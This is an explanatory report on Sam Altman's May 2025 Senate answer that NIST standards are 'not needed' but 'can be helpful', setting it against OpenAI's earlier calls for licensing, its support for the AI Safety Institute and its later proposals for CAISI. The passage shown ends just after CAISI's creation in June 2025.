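# Sam Altman's May 2025 Senate answer on whether NIST should set AI standards

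## What was Altman asked about NIST, and what did he answer?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 8 May 2025 he testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Early in the questioning, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. According to the committee's official record of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), she asked, "Do we need NIST to set standards?" and wanted a yes or no from each witness. Altman answered first, saying, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

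The other three each said only yes: Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a cloud company built for AI work; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Only Altman did not give a plain yes, although OpenAI was then a voluntary partner of the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST that tested advanced AI models.

Cantwell asked the question while Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, was presiding. Her written follow-up to Altman, in the appendix to the record, refers to "my question regarding NIST standards". Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, had opened the hearing and returned to preside after Cantwell and one more senator had finished. He later asked his own question about standards, which concerned a rule that would make developers get government approval before releasing a model.

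### The argument before the question

Cruz had called the hearing to make a case against regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave its purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. In his opening statement, he criticized voluntary guidance. He said some of his colleagues wanted a testing regime and government "guidance documents", "seemingly something out of Orwell", to usher in "what they call best practices", and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported this. He called such documents "a wolf in sheep's clothing", even with industry's approval.

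Cruz did not name NIST, but its best-known work on AI could fairly be called guidance documents and best practices. The agency's AI Risk Management Framework, released in 2023, is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that build or use AI systems. NIST added a companion for generative AI in 2024. News From The States reports that companies often look to the framework for common language because there are no federal AI regulations.

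Cantwell spoke next and took the other side. "We are going to move fast because we are going to set standards," she said. She regretted that seven of the committee's bills had stalled the year before, including one on NIST standards that she had written with the Republican Todd Young. So the witnesses had already heard the committee's two leaders disagree about standards. Altman then said in his opening remarks that Cruz's speech had inspired him. Deference to the chairman may partly explain his later answer, but the other three witnesses had heard the same speech and still said yes.

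### What Cantwell wanted from standards

Sheehy had just asked how to keep AI companies investing in America and ahead of China, and Cantwell said she would continue "that same theme generally about competitiveness". After the yes-or-no round, she explained that she wanted standards for AI "just like with electricity", and wanted NIST to do something that would "allow us to move much faster". A little later she said that establishing HTTP and TCP/IP, the protocols that carry web pages and internet traffic, had helped the country move faster.

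The comparison rests on the idea that when every manufacturer builds to the same plug, voltage or protocol, their products work together and nobody has to negotiate each connection separately. Intrator made the same point at the hearing, saying that standards give people a common vocabulary, "which allows for acceleration".

Cantwell also used "standards" to mean the terms on which America sells AI chips abroad. In her opening statement, she said foreign buyers should not divert chips to China, the United States should have some way to verify this, and American cloud companies should have access to the buyer's market. She raised the subject again with the witnesses, using Malaysia as her example. She feared another Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment had spread through many countries' networks before the United States warned about its security. She proposed a "tech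 NATO", in which the five most sophisticated technological democracies would set the rules and tell others not to buy from suppliers with a government back door. Little of this falls to NIST, because export controls belong to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Cantwell's question did not mention frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), safety tests, or even the words "artificial intelligence", though the setting made clear that AI was the subject. In *Transcript*, the journalist Lima-Strong (2025) listed Altman's answer among the hearing's key moments, under the heading that he "repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation", and described the question as being about "more limited proposals" for NIST to set AI standards. But Cantwell had not put any particular proposal to him, and she asked about the AI Safety Institute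 separately, in writing.

### Who makes a standard

Smith said yes, but told Cantwell that NIST was "where standards go to be adopted" and "not necessarily where they first go to be created". She agreed at once and said she had in mind bodies such as the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that publishes technical standards, where industry contributes and adoption follows. Smith added that the government would still need to work on getting the rest of the world to accept the resulting standards.

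His correction describes the American system fairly well. NIST was founded in 1901 and is part of the Department of Commerce. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency and the national measurement institute, with no control over what other federal agencies do about standards, though it advises them. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* explains that the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs those agencies to adopt "voluntary consensus standards" wherever possible and to avoid writing their own. The act also makes NIST the coordinator.

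The details are in Circular A-119, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the current version OMB (2016) defines a standard broadly. The term covers rules and guidelines for products and processes, definitions of terms, test methods, and formats for exchanging information, but not codes of ethics. For a standard to count as a voluntary consensus standard, the body behind it has to meet five conditions:

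- Openness: any interested party can take part, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: participants get notice, time to review drafts, and a fair way of resolving conflicting views.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

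A federal agency must use a consensus standard rather than a government one unless doing so would be illegal or impractical, and if it uses a government standard instead, it must report why through NIST. But where no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency develop its own. That exception could matter a good deal for AI. Smith wrote after the hearing that there was "a dearth of consensus reference points", even within industry, on which AI risks are most likely and how to evaluate them.

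On AI, NIST presents itself as a coordinator. Its plan for international work on AI standards calls the federal government "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. NIST has also started a pilot project called "Zero Drafts", intended to speed up the creation of AI standards and bring more people into the process. It has kept this approach since the hearing. In its March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, NIST champions an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach.

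Smith's phrase is less accurate about adoption than about creation. NIST does not adopt standards on the government's behalf, because each agency decides which ones to use in its own rules and purchases. NIST does write some standards itself, most famously for encryption on federal computer systems, so Smith was sensible to say "not necessarily."

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard until a law, a regulation or a contract requires it. The usual legal route is incorporation by reference. Agencies must publish their rules, and NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference* (2016) explains that they can meet this duty by referring to material already published elsewhere. A technical document written by a private association can therefore become part of federal regulation without an agency reprinting its text.

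Federal regulations often incorporate standards by reference. NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* contains 20,562 entries covering 8,719 standards. The Department of Homeland Security's marine engineering rules, for instance, cite documents from the private standards body ASTM International and from the American Boat and Yacht Council.

Procurement is the other main route. An agency can write a standard into its purchasing terms, so that companies must meet the standard to make the sale, though companies that don't sell to the government can ignore it. According to StandardsPortal, a regulator may also accept a standard as one way, but not the only way, to comply with a rule. Or it may treat the standard as purely advisory, in which case a firm that follows it could still break the regulation.

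Cruz told the witnesses later in the hearing that "standards is often code word for regulations". These routes give the remark some basis, because a document that begins as a voluntary agreement among engineers can end up in the Code of Federal Regulations. But NIST cannot take that step for the rest of the government, which requires action by Congress or by an agency with the power to regulate or buy.

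### What the other witnesses meant by yes

After the hearing, Cantwell sent all four companies written questions about NIST standards, and their replies gave detail that a one-word answer had left out. Su cited NIST's risk management framework as an example, saying it helped American competitiveness because NIST had developed it in a transparent public process, which raises customers' confidence. She thought industry groups should lead on some standards, such as those for chip design, and wanted NIST to work with industry on standards that protect national security, such as those for cybersecurity.

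Intrator praised another NIST product, the Cybersecurity Framework, for giving firms a common vocabulary and voluntary guidelines. He wanted NIST to lay technical foundations for industry-led standards. His company, CoreWeave, had never formally collaborated with the agency, as far as it knew. In a separate answer to Senator Jacky Rosen, he said CoreWeave could not deploy its mix of hardware at the scale and speed its customers demand without the industry groups that define how the equipment fits together.

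Smith credited "industry-led voluntary standards" and NIST's ability to bring government, companies and civil society together. His request was the most specific of the three and the only one that dealt with testing AI for risks. He suggested that NIST could work out how to judge whether an evaluation (a structured test of a model's abilities or safety) is scientifically valid, and could assemble sets of evaluations for particular risks.

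None of the other three witnesses asked for NIST to impose requirements on AI companies. They supported an agency that convenes, measures and advises, and two of them cited guidance that NIST publishes itself after consulting widely, rather than consensus standards. When Cantwell wrote to Altman, he also named useful work that NIST could do. The roll call therefore makes the difference between him and the others look greater than it was, though he was the only one who declined, when asked in public, to call the agency necessary.

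### The two versions of the question

Cantwell's office issued its own transcript of her questioning, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). It has "to support development of" in square brackets where the official record has "to set". Altman's reply is the same in both, apart from a contraction.

Square brackets usually mark an editor's words, not the speaker's. Elsewhere in the transcript from Cantwell's office, they mark small grammatical repairs, such as a missing "with", but here they mark a different verb, which changes the role that the question gives NIST. The independent transcript that Lima-Strong published the day after the hearing also has "to set". The official record does contain errors, such as "ships" going to China in the passage on Malaysia, where Cantwell was plainly talking about chips. But she almost certainly said "to set", because two separate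 transcripts agree on the verb and the brackets in the third indicate that her office replaced her wording.

Cantwell's office most likely edited the question to reflect Smith's correction, which she had accepted within moments of asking. But the edit is unfair to Altman. He was answering whether the country needs NIST to set standards. Anyone who reads only the office's version will think he saw no need for NIST even to support standards that others write, which is a stronger refusal than the one he gave.

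Cantwell put her follow-up questions to Smith, Intrator and Su, the three who had said yes, and moved on to exports without asking Altman what he meant. Later in the hearing, Altman came close to making Smith's distinction when he told Cruz that a government body could adopt standards once the industry had worked out what they should be.

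## What did Altman mean by saying NIST standards were not needed but could help?

Altman probably meant that AI companies did not need NIST to write their standards, but that the agency could help later by making official what the industry had settled on. He did not explain the remark at the hearing, though other senators also asked him about standards, testing and regulation, and Cantwell later asked him in writing to explain it. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), does not mention NIST or technical standards. The word "standard" appears only where he hopes that democratic AI will become the global standard.

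### His answers to other senators

Cruz raised standards first. In the official record on GovInfo, he blamed the EU's "stifling standards" for killing the technology industry in Europe. He then asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI," which would require government approval before release. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

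Altman's explanation covered much more than prior approval. He said AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that nobody can make the best models without all three. He worried, for example, about American limits on training data that would leave companies less competitive than foreign rivals. He then said he was "nervous about standards being set too early", but "totally fine" with a government body adopting them "once the industry figures out what they should be". Cruz had asked about standards, regulation and prior approval in one question, and Altman answered them together, which made it easy to misreport what he had called disastrous.

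Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next. He said he did not think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. "No," Altman said. "I think some policy is good." He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this as he learned "more about how the world works". People want products that are generally safe, he said, just as airline passengers want to trust the plane without testing it themselves. The comparison supports more regulation than he seems to have intended, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

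John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether independent evaluations, "based on standards" and done voluntarily by qualified people, could help validate OpenAI's own tests. Altman said they could, and that outside testers had found problems the company missed. He called these testers and red teamers (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) "a critical part of that process". He did not say what standards they should use.

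Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, another Democrat, came closest to repeating Cantwell's question when he asked why federal investment in research and standards bodies was crucial to the witnesses' companies. Altman replied that standards can speed up innovation, but that industry should first work out what they are, because a bad standard "can really set things back". He predicted that the industry would discover a new protocol as important as HTTP "through some fits and starts". Once that happened, he said, "officially adopting that can be helpful."

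Altman had used nearly the same words to Cantwell, so this is the best guide to what he meant. His view was close to Smith's point that NIST adopts standards more than it creates them, but Altman was also making an argument about timing.

### His written explanation

Cantwell's written question credited Altman with saying that NIST standards could help American competitiveness. He had said only that they could help, but he accepted her version and gave the example of 5G mobile networks. He wrote that China had subsidized and supported its companies in the bodies that set 5G standards, and that their influence had shaped the rules. He saw similar dynamics in AI and said NIST could help American companies navigate these bodies, especially "non-legacy technology companies", a description that fits OpenAI.

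Cantwell also asked which standards NIST should develop and promote. Altman named three jobs:

- Measurement science for evaluations. NIST's benchmarks, test beds and other measurement work could improve the methods for testing what models can do, and give the industry "a common vocabulary around safety and security".
- Harmonizing risk frameworks. Several countries were proposing their own rules for managing the risks of frontier systems, and NIST could help to align them so that American products reach new markets more easily.
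- Standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Agents will change how people and programs do things on the internet, and NIST could "help drive and establish" consensus standards for them.

None of these would require a company to do anything. But the list gives NIST a larger and earlier role than Altman did at the hearing, where he wanted the government to wait until industry had found the answer. If NIST helps to drive agent standards, it takes part in finding that answer. OpenAI's policy staff probably reviewed his written answers, so they may be a better guide to the company's position than what he said at the hearing. They were also a reply to a senator who had made clear she wanted NIST to do more.

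Asked whether he supported the work of the US AI Safety Institute, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "a constructive partnership" with it on national security risks. He called this "a good model" for voluntary cooperation between government and companies. He did not say yes, nor did he endorse Cantwell's description of the institute as critical to making sure that the most advanced models are fully tested. In a reply to Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, he wrote that the partnership "relies on skilled technical experts on the government side". But when Cantwell asked how OpenAI had benefited from the National Science Foundation, NIST or the Energy Department's laboratories, all his examples came from the laboratories.

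Altman answered some of the other written questions on voluntary measures more directly than others. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still stood by two sets of promises. Altman said it remained committed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. On the commitments made to the Biden administration, he said only that OpenAI continued to prioritize safe, secure and transparent AI. Rosen asked whether voluntary cybersecurity standards for large or high-risk models would help to establish trust. This was close to Cantwell's original question, but explicitly about voluntary standards. Altman described OpenAI's own security practices at some length but did not say whether such standards would help.

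### Protocols, evaluations and permission

Speakers at the hearing used "standards" to mean protocols that let systems work together, methods for evaluating models, or government permission to release them. Altman's position looks much more consistent when we separate these meanings.

Cantwell had protocols such as HTTP in mind when she said standards would help America move faster, and Altman agreed that they could. He objected only to the government choosing a protocol before the industry had tried the alternatives.

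An evaluation method specifies which tasks to give a model, under what conditions, and how to score the results. Without agreed methods, two laboratories can test the same model and get results that nobody can compare. Altman welcomed outside testing and wanted NIST to improve the science behind it. But when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked what standards or metrics OpenAI used to check its models' output for correctness, he said that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were becoming less of a problem, and named no metric. When Rosen suggested a standard benchmark for antisemitism in AI models, he replied that OpenAI already worked with civil society on the subject, but did not commit to a benchmark. He also did not say whether companies should have to use any methods NIST develops.

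Altman rejected a requirement to get permission before release. His main worry was delay, he told Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican who had asked what went wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI staff joked among themselves about announcing a "great new thing not available in the EU", because of the long process there before a model could be released. He feared that Europeans would be consistently months behind. He did not say which rules caused the delay. The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release, so his example shows that regulation can be slow even without formal prior approval.

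Altman could praise the AI Safety Institute and oppose requiring approval before a model's release without contradicting himself, because the institute could test a model that OpenAI chose to share but could not block its release. He still spoke well of voluntary testing in September 2026, calling the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

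A voluntary test can easily become a condition for release. If NIST publishes a respected method for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon, Congress can later require every model to pass that test before release. A company that fears prior approval therefore has some reason to be wary of official evaluation methods, even voluntary ones. Smith agreed with Altman about the danger of "preapproval requirements", yet at the end of the hearing he wanted the federal government to be able to lead on "pre-release reviews". Such reviews differ from preapproval only if a company may release its model whatever the reviewers find.

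### Whether the government should wait

Altman's case for waiting depends on lock-in. Once many companies have built products around a standard, they can change it only if they all switch together, so a poor early choice can remain in use long after engineers have found something better. He told Luján that there were many historical examples of bad standards, but he didn't name any.

The history of TCP/IP, which Cantwell had cited, offers some support. In 1990 the federal government began requiring its agencies, under a NIST standard, to buy networking products that supported OSI, a rival family of protocols. TCP/IP won in the market anyway, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Officials had backed the wrong protocols too early, the kind of mistake Altman feared. But this did not lock the country into OSI, because buyers outside government were free to ignore the standard.

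Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had written the stalled NIST bill with Cantwell, argued the opposite, suggesting that other countries would go ahead without consulting the United States if it adopted no standards through NIST or some other federal body. Smith agreed, using privacy as an example. He said the United States never passed a national privacy law while Europe passed two, and most American companies of any size now follow European rules at home because running one system is more efficient. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said. He also shared some of Altman's caution, warning that a country can go too soon, "before the standards have really come together". When Young asked whether anyone had "violent objections" to Smith's position, Altman raised none.

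Smith's example supports NIST standards less than it seems to, because European privacy rules spread as law, which companies had to obey to do business in Europe. A voluntary American standard would hardly have prevented that, though a federal privacy law might have. Altman's written example of 5G supports Young better, since the contest over 5G took place inside standards bodies. If American companies wait to agree among themselves, others may shape the standard before they join. But the government can help them take part without first setting a national standard, which is roughly what Altman asked of NIST. On this point he and Young agreed more than their remarks at the hearing suggest.

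The argument for letting industry go first is also stronger for protocols than for evaluations. Companies can try rival protocols and see which ones developers adopt. Evaluations test the companies' own models, so each company has an interest in methods that make its models look safe. Waiting for the companies to agree gives them a good deal of influence over the methods chosen. A test method is also probably easier to revise than a protocol because fewer products depend on it, so an early mistake would do less harm.

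Altman never said how anyone would know that the industry had figured out its standards, or whether outside researchers and users would have a say in them. Their involvement could matter legally. Federal policy on voluntary consensus standards calls for a balance of interests, so a standard that only a few AI companies agreed on might not qualify.

### How commentators read the testimony

Critics took Altman to be rejecting almost any oversight, and one widely read summary exaggerated his position. Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had used the word "disastrous" for proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them. This was a mistake, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can vet a model thoroughly without needing permission to release it.

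In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeated the summary and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its systems at all. But at the hearing Altman had discussed external testers, and Smith had described a Deployment Safety Board on which OpenAI and Microsoft decide together whether a model is safe to deploy. Altman later told Schatz in writing that OpenAI carried out extensive safety testing and that an independent committee of its board oversaw major releases. These are the companies' own accounts and don't show that the testing was good enough, but they rule out the idea that Altman thought testing before release would be a disaster.

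Others reported the exchange correctly. Mowshowitz's own post quotes Peter Wildeford, who wrote that Altman had called it disastrous to require government approval. GigaLaw's news digest, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, also reports this in its text, though its headline applies the word to regulation in general. Both Wildeford and GigaLaw contrasted the answer with Altman's support for licensing at a 2023 Senate hearing.

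Mowshowitz was more accurate about standards. He paraphrased Altman's answer to Luján as "Absolutely no standards until we choose them for ourselves first", having told readers that anything he printed without quotation marks was a dramatization. The paraphrase correctly conveys that Altman wanted industry to choose standards first, but omits that he was willing to have the government then adopt them.

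Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took Altman to mean that industry could be trusted to work out both standards and guardrails on its own. That reading is fair for standards, but on guardrails it conflicts with what Altman told Schatz. A reader of the news coverage could easily have missed this. On the day of the hearing, Axios quoted Altman's reply about self-regulation from "I think some policy is good" and left out the "No" before it.

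Mowshowitz's broadest complaint was that "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a phrase Altman had used with Cruz, seemed to mean no regulation at all. Altman had said otherwise, but he did not name any binding safety duty that a federal framework should place on frontier model developers. He did agree with a risk-based approach when Klobuchar suggested one, and he told Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that a single "light touch" federal framework would be better than 50 sets of state rules.

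## What had OpenAI said about federal AI standards before the hearing?

On 16 May 2023, two years before he told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous, Altman recommended it to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was starting work on rules for AI. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. OpenAI's later requests were milder. In 2024 the company supported a government institute that would test models only with their makers' consent, and by March 2025 it wanted relief from state laws in return for taking part.

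### Licensing, standards and audits in 2023

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a federal license, and asked whether AI tools should need licenses too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He added that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency to oversee companies like his, and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licenses.

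Altman gave more detail to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman named three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and make sure that companies complied with safety standards.
- The safety standards would be specific tests that a model has to pass before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild.
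- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the required thresholds.

"Standards" here meant requirements a model had to pass, and the agency could not have judged a model without them. So in 2023 Altman thought the country needed official safety standards, at least for the most powerful systems, but he did not say that NIST should write them.

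In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman wrote that the government should consider "facilitating multi-stakeholder processes" in which a broad range of experts would develop safety standards and evaluation requirements and keep them up to date. This resembles NIST's usual work as a convener. He also wrote that OpenAI appreciated the agency's risk management framework and was researching how to apply it to its own models. But NIST's framework is voluntary, and a licensing system would have made the new standards compulsory. In writing, he softened the proposal slightly to "licensing or registration", and registration could mean only telling the government that a model exists.

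At the hearing itself, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, praised NIST's tests of facial recognition software for giving the public a useful scorecard. He asked whether independent laboratories should produce something similar for AI models. Altman called this "a great idea" and said companies should publish their own test results as well.

In 2023, Altman wanted more from the government than the other company witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators.

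Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to go by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

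Altman was already worried about falling behind China in 2023. When Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an AI agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He treated that danger then as a reason to design the agency carefully. The limits he set in 2023 do not explain why he later rejected the whole idea, because OpenAI's models had become much more capable by 2025 and were, if anything, closer to the point at which he had wanted licensing to begin.

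### The AI Safety Institute's origin and powers

Congress did not create a licensing agency, but in November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute could study models, test those that companies chose to share, and write voluntary guidance. It could not demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, including OpenAI, to contribute to its guidelines.

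Congress had not established the institute by law, so a later administration could close it or change its mission. (The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.) Its supporters in industry wanted Congress to establish it in statute, and Cantwell had a bill that would do so.

### OpenAI's support for the Cantwell-Young bill

Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 4178, in April 2024. Louisy (2024) reported in *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy* that OpenAI had endorsed it on 30 July. The other two bills concerned AI education and research.

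Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in a LinkedIn post. Watson (2024), in *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*, quotes her as writing, "We have consistently supported the mission of the institute". She described that mission as leading the government's efforts to ensure that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. She argued that the bill would give the institute Congress's backing as it worked to "minimize the potential risks posed by this new technology". Her arguments were about safety, whereas Cantwell presented NIST standards in 2025 mainly as a way to move faster.

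Watson also wrote that the bill would make the institute a federal authority "responsible for setting standards and guidelines", which overstates the institute's role. In the text that the committee approved, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), NIST's director would "support and contribute to the development of voluntary, consensus-based technical standards". These standards would cover ways of testing the parts of an AI system, from its training data and cloud infrastructure to the finished model. The institute would assess systems using only public information or what companies volunteered. The bill ruled out any new enforcement authority for the director and set up a program in which developers could voluntarily submit their models for testing.

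The committee adopted this text the day after OpenAI's endorsement, but the original version also relied on voluntary standards and work with outside standards bodies. OpenAI therefore supported testing and help with standards, without licensing.

Cantwell's spoken question in 2025, about NIST setting standards, went further than this bill. In its Senate Commerce Committee transcript, her office later gave the question wording close to the bill's. If she had asked it that way aloud, Altman would have been commenting on a task that OpenAI had already endorsed.

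LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records that the committee approved the amended bill on 31 July. *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, stressed the bill's bipartisan support, and Young said it would establish "voluntary standards and best practices". Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December. The Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

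### The industry letters

OpenAI also signed two joint letters supporting the institute, the first on 29 July 2024 with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. The signatories warned that without such a body the United States "risks ceding leadership" to countries already working on AI standards and tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They called the institute's mission "an urgent priority that deserves our full support".

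The second letter, organized by a technology trade association and an advocacy group (ITI and ARI, 2024), went to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 21 October. The two groups and more than 60 other organizations asked for a law by the end of the year to authorize and fund the institute. They wanted the institute to focus on research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They argued that the law would help the United States keep its influence over "science-backed standards", and that without it other countries might write the rules.

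The October letter contains the strongest language about NIST that OpenAI signed. The signatories called furthering NIST's efforts "essential to advancing U.S. AI innovation, leadership, and national security". AMD and Microsoft also signed it, while CoreWeave, the fourth company at the May 2025 hearing, was not on the list. Seven months later, Su and Smith said yes to Cantwell, as the letter would suggest, but Altman's answer was surprising given that OpenAI had signed it too.

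### The August 2024 testing agreement

Between the two letters, on 29 August 2024, the institute announced that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

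Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was happy to have arranged testing of its future models before release and thought it important for this to happen at the national level. He did not explain why, but California's legislature was then passing SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, so his comment was probably aimed partly at California officials.

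The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024. They assessed whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological research that someone might misuse, and how well it could develop software and AI. o1 did better than earlier models on some cybersecurity tasks, mainly in cryptography.

This agreement covered testing and set no pass mark, so nobody could say that o1 had met or failed a government standard. But the testers had to choose their methods, and an evaluation standard can be built from such choices. OpenAI had let a part of NIST help develop evaluation methods well before the industry agreed on any.

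### The March 2025 proposal to "reimagine" the institute

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration then asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a reply signed by Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs.

Lehane (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would get a single "front door" to the government, so that a developer worried about, say, biological weapons could go to one office to reach experts in several agencies. Lehane gave this office six tasks:

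- Work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to learn about AI's risks and abilities, partly through testing at secure federal sites.
- Compare American AI with that of rival countries, and check foreign models for back doors.
- Coordinate the development of technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against the national security risks they pose.
- Give American companies tools and classified intelligence to deal with threats such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese espionage.
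- Attract companies by easing their way into government contracts and protecting the information they share.
- Shield participating companies from state laws on the security of frontier models.

The last task was what OpenAI wanted in return for cooperation. Lehane complained about the 781 AI bills in the states that year and cited SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed, as an example of the laws he had in mind. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

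Fortune (2025) observed that the federal framework would not set rules of its own. Lehane did not make protection from state law depend on passing a test or meeting a standard. A company could therefore escape binding state rules by joining a federal program that imposed no binding requirements. This would serve the public less well than OpenAI, unless the government learned enough from voluntary testing to make up for the state laws it displaced.

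The proposal covered testing and standards but not licensing. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane stated a stronger principle, that developers and users should have freedom "in exchange for following clear, common-sense technical standards" for safety and be "held accountable when they don't". He did not say who should write or enforce the standards. He also asked the government to keep representing American companies in international safety and security standards bodies. Altman made much the same request when he wrote to Cantwell about 5G after the hearing.

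### Which positions conflict with the May answer

Altman's 2023 support for licensing directly contradicts what he told Cruz. It conflicts less directly with his answer to Cantwell, because he had never named NIST as the licensing agency or as the author of its tests. But he had also changed his mind about the government's role in standards. In 2023 he wanted the government to bring experts together to write safety standards and then enforce them. By 2025 he wanted it to wait until industry had decided what the standards should be.

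The testing agreement is consistent with Altman's answer, since a company can value NIST's testers without thinking the country needs NIST to set standards. OpenAI's support for the Cantwell-Young bill is also consistent with it. The bill would have had NIST assist with voluntary standards, and "It can be helpful" is a fair, if lukewarm, description of that role.

Altman's defenders could add that supporting a voluntary institute as useful doesn't mean calling it necessary. This argument fits Makanju's quoted remarks and the March submission, where the institute was only one possible home for the new office. It fits the October letter less well, because the letter called NIST's work on AI safety as a whole "essential". Cantwell asked only about setting standards, so Altman could consistently have thought the country needed NIST for testing but not for standards, though he didn't draw that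 distinction when she asked. Joint letters also tend to use stronger words than each signatory would choose alone, but OpenAI was free not to sign.

The March submission is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony, mainly because they differ on when the government should get involved. Eight weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had asked the government to coordinate standards while they were still being developed, whereas Altman told senators that the government should adopt them afterward. However, coordinating standards is a smaller role than setting them, and Lehane confined the task to national security risks. Companies have good reason to want early help there, because they cannot easily design a test for weapons risks without classified knowledge that only the government has. An internet protocol for AI agents needs no such knowledge, so Altman's answers make most sense if he had protocols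 in mind, but he spoke of standards in general.

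## What has OpenAI asked of CAISI since the hearing?

Since the hearing, OpenAI has asked for a larger role for CAISI, the body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it wanted CAISI to run voluntary tests and states to exempt participating companies from state safety rules. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, though CAISI would have no power to stop a release.

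### From Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025, less than four weeks after the hearing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST and keep the institute's voluntary approach. It would still make agreements with developers, test models for national security risks, write guidelines and help industry "develop voluntary standards".

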